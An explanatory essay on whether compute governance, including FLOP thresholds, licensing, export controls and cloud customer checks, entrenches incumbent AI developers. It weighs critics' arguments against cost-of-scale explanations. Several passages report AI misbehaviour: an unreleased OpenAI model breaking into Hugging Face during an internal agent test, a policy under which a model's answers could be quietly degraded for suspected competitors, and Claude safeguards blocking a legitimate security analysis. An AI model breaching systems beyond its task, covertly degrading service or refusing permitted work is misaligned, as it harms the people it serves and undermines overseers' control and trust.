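# Does Compute Governance Entrench Incumbent AI Developers?

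## What compute governance is and what entrenchment would mean

Compute governance is the use of control over computing power to influence how companies and states develop artificial intelligence. Governments impose duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of computing power, restrict where chip makers may sell, and require data centre suppliers to identify who is renting their chips. Some lawmakers also want the power to block a model's release. Critics say that such rules protect the leading companies, because a large developer can absorb costs and delays that would put a start-up out of business. Defenders answer that the price of AI chips concentrates the industry whatever regulators do, that lawmakers can exempt small firms, or that a few large developers are easier to oversee than many. Much of the dispute is about what "protect" means.

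### Compute, FLOP and the cost of a leading model

"Compute" is short for computing power, which in AI comes mostly from specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. Researchers measure the work these chips do in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week of continuous running. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size at which European law adds extra duties, would occupy about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 4,400 for twelve weeks. Real runs take longer because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

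Leading models need this much compute because of a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. Training exposes a model to a large body of data and gradually adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Larger models trained on more data make fewer errors, and errors fall at a predictable rate as compute rises. Developers have therefore spent more on compute. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, estimated that the compute used to train leading systems had grown 350 million-fold in 13 years.

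Better algorithms pull in the other direction. Each year it takes fewer operations to reach any fixed level of capability, so a newcomer can match an older model cheaply. Matching the current leader is harder, because the leader has the better algorithms too and runs them on more chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the most capable models to come from a small number of developers for as long as extra compute keeps paying off. (Five of the paper's nineteen authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, which critics of compute rules may find telling.)

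The same paper explains why regulators would pick compute over the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold from particular buyers. Large clusters draw enough power to be hard to hide, and very few companies design or manufacture the chips.

Most developers rent their chips. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market. The industry calls them hyperscalers, a label that often includes Oracle. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that most major developers of large models either belonged to one of the three or had a compute partnership with one. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

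### Four instruments

A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Heim and Koessler defend the threshold as a first filter because training compute is easy to calculate and a developer can estimate it before training starts. They would choose safeguards based on closer tests of what a model can do. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. American duties now come from state laws on frontier developers, which California, New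 York and Illinois have enacted (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

Licences and approvals go further, since they can stop a model before anyone uses it. In the United States, such controls are still only proposed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that senators were negotiating in September. A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. It was still in committee in late November, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). If officials do nothing, a developer that needs a licence must wait, while one subject only to a blocking power can proceed.

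Export controls limit where companies may send chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November 2026. It extends a licence requirement for advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Department sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to China. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced. The Department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

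The fourth instrument is modelled on banking's "know your customer" checks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies record who uses large amounts of compute, verify what those customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. The November 2026 rule puts part of this into force. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At their rated speed, these chips would need roughly five months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

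Exporters must obtain and keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers to show that they did not know of a forbidden use, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule's legal basis is open to dispute because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over that supply.

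### Concentration, market power and entrenchment

People who argue about these instruments often confuse three claims. A market is concentrated when a few firms hold most of it. A firm has market power when it can shut out rivals or charge more than competition would allow. Firms in a concentrated market can lack this power if customers switch easily or new firms keep arriving. Critics who say a rule entrenches the leaders mean that it has made their position harder to overturn than it would have been without the rule.

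That last claim is about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Suppose four companies train frontier models when a rule takes effect, and the same four do so five years later. If three challengers would have joined them without the rule, the rule entrenched the four. If rising chip costs would otherwise have driven two of them out, the rule may have kept the market more open than it would have been. An observer would see the same four companies in both cases. So neither a short list of leading developers today nor proof of their market power can show whether the rule entrenched them.

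When Heim, Fist and colleagues wrote in 2024, before the EU's threshold took effect, the US Federal Trade Commission and the UK's competition authority were already looking into the ties between AI developers and cloud companies. The price of data centres was an obvious reason for those ties. Heim, Fist and colleagues acknowledge the worry about competition, but predict that customer checks would have only a limited effect on it because the checks would reach only workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. They favour the checks, and their prediction might well be right, but nobody has measured the effect.

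Measuring entrenchment would take three kinds of evidence. The first is a cost that burdens small or new firms more than large ones, since without it the rule gives the leaders no relative advantage. The second is a change in which firms enter the market or in their market shares, because an uneven cost may still be too small to alter anyone's decisions. The third is a comparison with what happens without the rule, to separate the rule's effect from other changes at the time.

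The hard part is finding a suitable comparison. Researchers could compare developers just above a threshold with those just below it, or a jurisdiction that has the rule with one that doesn't. But there are few frontier developers, and they sell the same models worldwide, so a European law also changes what American and Chinese companies do. Chip prices and training costs change fast enough to hide a modest regulatory effect. Some instruments have no effects to measure yet, because the November 2026 rule is only weeks old and the licensing powers before Congress are drafts.

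### Four routes by which a rule could entrench

Compliance costs are the simplest route to entrenchment. If evaluations, paperwork and legal advice cost $10 million a year whatever the developer's size, they would take up 0.2 per cent of a $5 billion budget and 10 per cent of a $100 million one. A compute threshold can remove this problem by exempting the smaller company. Heim and Koessler argue that because training compute tracks spending, a threshold puts the burden on the developers best able to bear it. They add that as chips get cheaper, less wealthy developers will cross a fixed threshold. Adding a revenue test can help. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, which would leave out a challenger with a strong new model and few customers.

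Delay and discretion harm firms differently, through waiting and uncertainty. A six-month review hurts a start-up with one product and a year of cash more than a company with other income. Discretion also gives firms a reason to lobby officials, and established firms are more likely to have lobbyists. Sastry and colleagues list regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its regulator, among the objections to compute licences.

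Yet officials recently used their discretion to restrict a leading developer. On 12 June 2026, US export-control restrictions led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to halt access to two of them, and the government did not lift the restrictions until 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Losing its most advanced products for nearly three weeks is unlikely to have strengthened Anthropic's position, though it may have helped other incumbents.

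A rule can also decide who gets chips. In the five countries that the November 2026 rule added, companies with headquarters in the United States need no licence, though they must report every month, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A Malaysian cloud company must therefore wait for a licence to equip a data centre in Malaysia, but Microsoft does not. The exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, regardless of its size. CoreWeave, an American neocloud, qualifies just as Amazon does, while Nebius, headquartered in Amsterdam, does not. So the rule favours American companies over local ones without obviously favouring large American companies over small ones.

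The same rule's treatment of chip designers comes closer to entrenchment. Factories now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer holds "approved" or "authorized" status. Designers based in Israel, among other places, cannot qualify as "authorized", and they face immediate disruption unless they already had approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An Israeli company that already had approval therefore keeps a path to market that a younger one lacks.

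Control of standards and auditors is the least visible route to entrenchment. If regulators write their tests around what the leading developers already do, those developers comply at almost no extra cost, while newcomers must rebuild their methods to fit. Under a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically, and the developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That condition makes it harder to buy a favorable result, but it does less about an evaluator that gets its income, and probably its idea of good practice, from three or four large clients. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker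 than a rival House bill.

Cloud companies could be in a similar position. The proposal by Heim, Fist and colleagues would have them check what their customers are doing, and some of those customers build models that compete with the cloud companies' own. Sastry and colleagues would prefer that regulators decide who gets access and cloud companies only carry out the decision. They say cloud companies would otherwise approve too many customers for the sake of revenue. A start-up renting chips from a competitor might instead fear being refused access.

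### Who counts as an incumbent

The word "incumbent" covers companies whose interests conflict. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in models, the hyperscalers lead in cloud computing, and Nvidia leads in the supply of chips. An export control reduces Nvidia's sales, and Sastry and colleagues found chip makers among the sharpest critics of such controls. The same control can give an exempt American cloud company foreign customers that its local rivals cannot serve. Customer checks burden cloud companies of all sizes but cost nothing to a developer that owns its data centres and doesn't rent them out. A training-compute threshold burdens developers but adds no paperwork for Nvidia. Google trains models, rents out compute and designs its own AI chips, so one rule can help part of the company while costing another part money.

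## The case that compute rules protect the largest developers

Academic computer scientists, open-source developers, venture investors and conservative columnists have all argued that compute rules would help the biggest AI companies. Some expect licensing to concentrate the industry without achieving its purpose. Others say that developers could not release models freely if an official had to vouch for them first. The most prominent charge, common in American politics in 2025 and 2026, is that the leading companies ask for regulation to hold off competitors.

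### Licences that hold for a few years

By 2023 OpenAI and others had proposed that developers of the most powerful models should need a licence. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) first responds that such a rule would be hard to enforce. A malicious developer won't apply for a licence, so the state must find unlicensed training runs, perhaps by having data centres report customers who use a lot of compute. That works only while a dangerous model needs a lot of compute, and the amount keeps falling. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, needed 384 A100 chips for 60 days, which Narayanan and Kapoor estimate cost under $1 million. Even at the chips' full rated speed, that run comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixteenth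 of the EU's threshold.

To keep a capability from anyone without a licence, officials would therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller customers in more and more countries. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that licensing only the largest runs might be easier to enforce, but they think it would delay the spread of a capability by a few years at most.

During those years only a handful of companies could lawfully build the best models. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to harm competition and make some risks worse. When thousands of apps run on one model, a security flaw in it exposes them all. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, a candidate it misjudges is rejected by all of them. A few developers would also decide what counts as acceptable speech for millions of chatbot users, and might sway their opinions. The licensed companies could dismiss critics of the rules as outsiders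 who lack expertise.

The two halves of this argument are in some tension, because a licence doesn't keep competitors out for long if unlicensed developers can soon build the same models. The argument works only if the licence restrains law-abiding companies but not others. That is plausible, since a start-up that wants corporate customers has to follow the law, while a criminal group can ignore it.

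The argument is weaker against a threshold that regulators raise as the frontier advances. Such a threshold would cover only a few very large clusters, which officials can find, and it would let older capabilities spread. Supporters of licensing may think a few years' head start on each new capability is worth some concentration. Narayanan and Kapoor think it isn't, but they don't measure the benefit of the head start or the harm from concentration.

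### Open-weight models and the gatekeeper

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) is an early statement of the open-source developers' case. Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, wrote it in response to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and raised the possibility of licensing them. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

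Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm. A developer who must guarantee this has to keep the model on its own servers and offer the public a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still adapt the full model to new tasks, study its parameters and use it to build its successor, while outsiders get only what the service allows. Licensing strengthens this advantage with a legal barrier, because a newcomer needs permission before it may match the leaders.

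An open-weight model would fail such a test even if it were trained on the same data and with the same method as an approved closed model. Its developer couldn't offer the same assurance, because anyone who downloaded the model could retrain it for another purpose. A rule that requires this assurance therefore effectively bans open-weight release.

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. According to *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, developers would have had to certify before training that their models would not enable "hazardous capabilities", and a developer who misled the new regulator could have gone to jail for perjury. Few people would sign such a certification for a model they planned to give away.

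A power to halt models after release creates a similar problem. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies from other people's machines, so a cautious official would have to block an open model before its weights were released. Open developers can still meet duties to publish a safety plan or report test results, so Howard's argument applies much more to approval and blocking powers than to transparency laws.

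Howard would regulate use instead. Governments could check high-risk applications, require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure places such as chemical laboratories. He reasons that a model does nothing until someone uses it, so developing one can't be harmful. But in July 2026, after he made this argument, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, while running as a group of agents in an internal test. Howard could call the test a use, because OpenAI had connected the model to other systems, but a rule that covered only products on sale would not have applied to it.

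The same incident is also his side's best recent example. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (2026), Hugging Face couldn't analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude models, whose safeguards block many cybersecurity requests, and used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, instead.

Howard concedes, as later critics of regulation tend not to, that if AI progress levels off, the rules would at worst be unnecessary and let companies capture a fairly valuable market, which society could live with. His grave warnings apply only if AI becomes enormously powerful, because being excluded from it would matter most then. Shortly before, he had written with Narayanan and the philosopher Seth Lazar that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, 2023).

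By 2026 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was describing much of this exclusion as already under way. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to a "permissioned frontier" in which a few private companies now decide who may work on the most advanced AI. His example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen the answers of users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained. Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded with public and philanthropic money, that would give independent scientists frontier-scale compute.

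Konwinski blames concentration in the AI industry on the incentives of a few organisations and the cost of training, which he puts in the billions of dollars for a new frontier model. Compute rules did not cause that concentration. It is a reason to worry about also giving the same companies legal privileges, but it shows how concentrated the industry can become without them.

### Queues and a fixed threshold

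David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture. In October 2025 he said that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic had just backed SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

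By August 2026 the argument had moved on to whether AI models should need approval before release. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an AI version of FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called the idea a government agency in disguise and "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in line for tests, as drugs and aircraft do for years, while China would not wait. He predicted "pure regulatory capture" but didn't explain why a queue would favour large companies. The most likely reason is that they have other income to rely on while they wait.

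Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, makes a more careful version of this argument. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require continuous outside assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The newsletter concedes that small labs would escape this requirement, but it worries about the supply of qualified assessors. Developers in the tier below would need annual audits, and the largest developers could keep the few good auditors on retainer. The newsletter adds that if officials halted a small developer's model, the developer's investors and engineers might leave before an appeal was over.

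In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) grants that food safety rules probably do favour restaurant chains, but notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison doesn't help much with frontier AI, where four or five developers lead and losing even one serious challenger would matter a good deal more than a city losing a few dozen restaurants.

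Sacks's most specific objection is to the training-compute threshold, which he puts at 10²⁵ FLOP, in the bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he said the threshold was about one-hundredth of the compute of today's leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

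If only the cost of compute is counted, the arithmetic supports Sacks. Narayanan and Kapoor gave a 2023 rental price of $1.44 to $4.10 an hour for an A100 chip. At those prices, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $13 million to $37 million if the chips ran at full rated speed, and perhaps two or three times as much in practice. Many start-ups can raise that much. Proposed thresholds have also fallen. In 2025 Anthropic called SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP an acceptable starting point, which is ten times the figure Sacks attributes to the company's draft.

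But a compute threshold can be combined with a financial test. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the June 2026 framework on which Anthropic based the draft would cover only developers that also have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. If the bill keeps that test, most Silicon Valley companies would be exempt. However, if a frontier model costs billions, as Konwinski estimates, a serious challenger will pass $1 billion in research spending before it has much income. The rule would then still burden the kind of firm that could displace the leaders.

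### The cartel charge

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the leading companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He wanted outside evaluators in their offices, federal regulation of frontier developers, and a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Sacks told them in a post to "go ahead", arguing that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to have their preferred evaluators police competitors who weren't at the frontier. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post.

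The American Conservative argues that frontier companies lose money because each must keep spending on training or fall behind. If all slowed down together, each could spend less without losing its place. Every member of such an agreement would be tempted to cheat, so members would need to see inside one another's operations, and the article argues that evaluators would make this possible. It compares evaluators to the published freight rates that helped American railway cartels catch members offering secret discounts. It also cites Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, whose Depression-era plan for industrial cartels exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees.

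A cartel must also keep outsiders from taking its business, and whether a rule does this depends on how the government writes it. If only the leaders slow down, everyone else catches up. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so a six-week pause by the leaders alone could close about a third of the gap. A cap on capability for everyone would also let followers catch up. Of these rules, only a speed limit on leaders and followers alike would preserve the existing order and justify the charge of a cartel. On 30 November Amodei proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Its effect on competition would depend on whether it also applied to companies that were still catching up.

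In the same announcement, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. This partly meets Sacks's request for a slowdown that didn't wait for legislation.

### Motive and effect

Sacks's accusation of fear-mongering and the suggestion that Amodei's real target is open models are claims about motive. The objections about audit costs, queues and the impossibility of guaranteeing an open-weight model concern the rules' effects. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, but their argument about enforcement and concentration does not depend on that claim. The American Conservative itself allows that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions.

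Even if the leaders of every frontier company believe all they say about danger, an annual audit takes a larger share of a challenger's budget than of an incumbent's, and an open developer can't control what people do with its weights. Regulators would still ask the leading companies how to test advanced models, because those companies know most about it. Economists say a measure raises rivals' costs when it burdens a company's competitors more than the company itself, and the company can gain from this without having intended it.

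A company can also have a selfish reason to support rules that don't hurt its rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, attacked the draft as too weak. He thought Anthropic was trying to protect itself from government enforcement and stricter state laws. If he is right, Anthropic's motive was commercial, but the bill would reduce the burden on any developer those state laws cover, including challengers.

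Endorsements are similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic backed an Illinois law that covers only the very largest developers, and a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes the endorsements as a sign that the companies expect compliance to be easy. The opponents have interests too, since venture investors own stakes in the start-ups they speak for.

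### What the critics predict

The claims about effect can be tested once a rule is in force.

| Prediction | Who makes it | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed developers soon match licensed models | Narayanan and Kapoor | Models above the licensed capability appear outside the system within a few years | Licensed developers keep a capability to themselves for much longer |
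| Smaller firms pay proportionately more | Amuse on X, Townhall | Compliance takes a larger share of challengers' budgets, or they wait longer for assessors | Exemptions leave challengers with little to pay |
| Thresholds reach down to smaller firms | Sacks | Developers far behind the frontier become subject to the rules | Lawmakers raise the line, or financial tests keep them out |
| Entry falls | Howard, Sacks | Fewer new developers appear than in similar places without the rule, or firms halt training just below the line | New developers cross the line at the earlier rate |
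| Open-weight releases stop | Howard | Developers withhold weights and cite the rule | Strong open models keep appearing under the rule |
| Joint pacing preserves the leaders' position | The American Conservative | Leaders cut spending and their lead holds | Followers close the gap during a slowdown |

Training runs that stop just short of a threshold would be much stronger evidence than a drop in new entrants, since cost alone gives a developer no reason to stop there. Withholding a model's weights is weak evidence unless the developer cites the rule, because a company may keep a model closed simply to charge for it.

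## The case that the cost of scale, not regulation, concentrates the industry

The critics assume that a rule would stop challengers who could otherwise catch up. Their opponents reply that training costs and scarce chips had reduced the field to a handful of companies before any government set a compute threshold. Some of these opponents, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, add that lawmakers can write rules that burden only the leading companies. Several competition researchers agree about the effect of costs and chip scarcity but conclude that governments should intervene more, starting with the cloud companies.

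### Rules that burden only the leaders

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker argued, according to The Tribune's summary, that the answer to AI's risks might be to distribute the technology widely instead of concentrating it through regulation. Amodei replied on X on 15 August that this was a "false choice". He wrote that people in Silicon Valley tend to treat all regulation as a gift to established companies, while many outsiders see it as a check on corporate power. He thinks the effect depends on what a rule contains. He drew an analogy to the courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice does.

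Amodei said Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. California's SB 53 exempts companies below a financial threshold, which he put at $500 million. The safety tests Anthropic has urged the federal government to adopt would be stricter for frontier models than for less advanced ones. Anthropic's preferred version of a coordinated slowdown would restrain only the very best models. Under such rules, a follower would save money and, more importantly, time. If testing delayed a leader's release by three months and a follower's by one, a follower six months behind would end up four months behind.

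Lighter duties below a threshold give followers an advantage that shrinks as they catch up. Amodei also supports testing open-weight models when they get close to the frontier, so a challenger would face the full duties just as it came close to overtaking the leaders. The lighter duties therefore help companies close the gap more than they help them take the lead.

Not everything Amodei has asked for fits his description, either. In July he opposed a ban on open-weight models because it would mainly shield American companies from competition, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models*. But he also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. He defends both measures on security grounds, chiefly the danger that the Chinese state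 could use superior AI for military dominance. That danger may justify them, but they burden followers rather than leaders and make it harder for some of Anthropic's competitors to catch up.

Sastry and colleagues proposed more detailed limits in 2024. They would exempt consumer hardware and non-AI chips from compute rules. They estimate that data centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They would impose controls in advance only where the possible harm is too large to compensate afterwards. Regulators would review thresholds at least once a year.

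They also wrote that 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold for customer checks in President Biden's order, would cost at least $100 million to buy from a cloud company, more than any university laboratory or start-up would spend. But their own assumptions, H100 chips running at 30 per cent of rated speed and renting for about $5.60 an hour, put the price at roughly $520 million. The exemption was therefore more generous in 2024 than they claimed, though it narrows every year that chips get cheaper and the threshold stays the same.

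The paper's other safeguards address official discretion through public comment on draft rules, judicial review, inspectors inside the regulator and protection for whistle-blowers. These procedures matter most to companies that have just outgrown the exemption for small firms, because such companies now depend on an official's decision.

### Why training costs favour a few developers

Amodei conceded in the same post that AI tends to concentrate power, and he blamed scaling laws, as Ma (2026) also reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. The economic argument for that claim predates most of the rules in dispute. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, started from the fact that a developer pays to train a model once, however many customers then use it. If training costs F and each unit of use costs c, the average cost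 of q units is F/q + c.

Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on equally good models that cost $1 per unit to serve. One sells a billion units, at an average cost of $2, and the other sells 100 million, at an average cost of $11. The larger developer can charge $3 and make a profit, but the smaller one would lose $8 per unit at that price. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could, and Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly.

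Other forces also concentrate the industry. One company can adapt its models to many uses more cheaply than separate companies could build a model for each. Early leaders gain an advantage, though they must keep spending on marketing and distribution to hold it. Skilled researchers, data and chips are scarce. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, where open models were already multiplying.

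The best evidence for this view is that the industry was concentrated before Biden's order and the EU's AI Act introduced compute thresholds, so the thresholds cannot have caused that concentration. Vipra and Korinek described a market with a few leading developers, most of them backed by large technology companies, in September 2023, a month before the order and almost a year before the Act took force.

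Their forecast of natural monopoly has held up less well, since an early lead evidently did not determine which company would dominate. In mid-2023 OpenAI was the clear leader, and Anthropic was one of its smaller competitors. By August 2026 Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of $65 billion, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites.

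One reason may be that serving customers costs more than in the simple model. If each unit in the example cost $10 to serve, the larger developer's average cost would be $11 and the smaller one's $20, so the larger developer's cost advantage would shrink from more than five to one to less than two to one. Developers must also pay for training again with each new generation of models, which gives rivals a regular chance to overtake. But high serving costs make access to chips more important. Amodei pointed out that although anyone may download an open-weight model, the companies with the most compute can do the most with it.

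### Chips, clouds and the companies that rent them

Scale is expensive partly because so few companies supply what it requires. Vipra and Myers West (2023), in *Computational Power and AI*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group, traced the shortage from the factory to the cloud. Nvidia designed the leading AI chips, and most AI developers had learned to use its CUDA software, which made other chips harder to adopt. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured those chips. A new chip factory cost about $7 billion in 2017 and more than $20 billion six years later. (Jai Vipra co-wrote this study as well as the paper with Korinek, so the two are not fully independent.)

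*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies four chokepoints: compute, data, access to the best models, and the app stores and software through which products reach users. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world market for cloud services of every kind in early 2024, and Corrigan thinks their share of AI work may be larger.

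OpenAI's early history is his main example. ChatGPT gained a million users within five days of its release in November 2022, but it earned almost nothing and, by one estimate, cost $700,000 a day to run. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and cloud credits. In return it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, received a licence to use its models, and would take 75 per cent of its profits until the investment was repaid and 49 per cent after that. Even a start-up with such a popular product had tied itself to an established company within about two months of the product's release, without any AI regulation pushing it to do so.

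Switching cloud companies is also expensive. Each one has its own technical environment, so a developer that moves must retrain its staff and rework its products, and some cloud companies charge customers for taking their data out. Cloud companies can also learn from what their customers build. Vipra and Myers West found that start-ups often considered this when choosing a cloud supplier, because they feared the supplier would launch a competing model.

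Corrigan concedes that the rise of CoreWeave and Oracle's recovery suggest that the cloud market is easier to enter than some economists supposed. Nvidia helped by giving smaller cloud companies early access to its chips, since it did not want to depend on a few giant customers that were designing their own. Entry therefore depended partly on the interests of another dominant company.

### Antitrust and duties to serve rivals

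If costs and suppliers concentrate the industry, repealing safety rules would not open it up. Vipra and Korinek want competition authorities to stop leading developers from deterring new competitors with tactics such as selling below cost or taking over the markets for products built on their models. They would also regulate the leaders somewhat like public utilities, with standards for price, quality and equal access.

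Among the milder remedies for cloud companies, Corrigan suggests requiring cloud systems to work together and banning fees for moving data out, which would make it easier for customers to leave. Vipra and Myers West propose a non-discrimination duty, under which a cloud company could not refuse a customer or charge it more because the two compete. The duty would also prevent a cloud company from using customer checks to turn away a rival in the name of safety, but only if regulators defined the safety grounds for refusal. Otherwise, the company could choose its own.

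A more drastic remedy would split the cloud companies' model-building arms from their cloud businesses. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can subsidise their AI work with cloud profits and use their own data centres at cost, while other developers pay rental prices. Separation would end both advantages, but it might also cut off a source of funding for challengers, since OpenAI and Anthropic have obtained much of their compute through investments by these companies. It is hard to say whether independent developers would gain or lose overall.

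The best historical evidence that intervention can help newcomers is Corrigan's account of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. A 1956 antitrust settlement required AT&T to license all its patents, more than 7,800, free of charge. Economists found that later innovation building on those patents rose by 15 per cent in fields outside telecommunications, much of it by small and medium-sized companies. Compute is harder to share, because any number of companies can use a patent at once, but a chip that is training one developer's model can't train another's. A duty to treat customers equally gives start-ups fairer access to chips but doesn't increase the supply.

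Antitrust cases are slow as well. Corrigan warns that a court may rule after the damage has become irreversible, and that a judgment usually binds only one company or a small group. He therefore prefers general rules for platforms to litigation alone.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) apply the argument to the current debate in Congress. They say the United States never properly regulated the markets AI depends on, including cloud computing, data, search and app stores. A law covering a few frontier developers may be necessary, they argue, but it would not regulate those markets. They want Congress to create an expert agency to handle safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection together.

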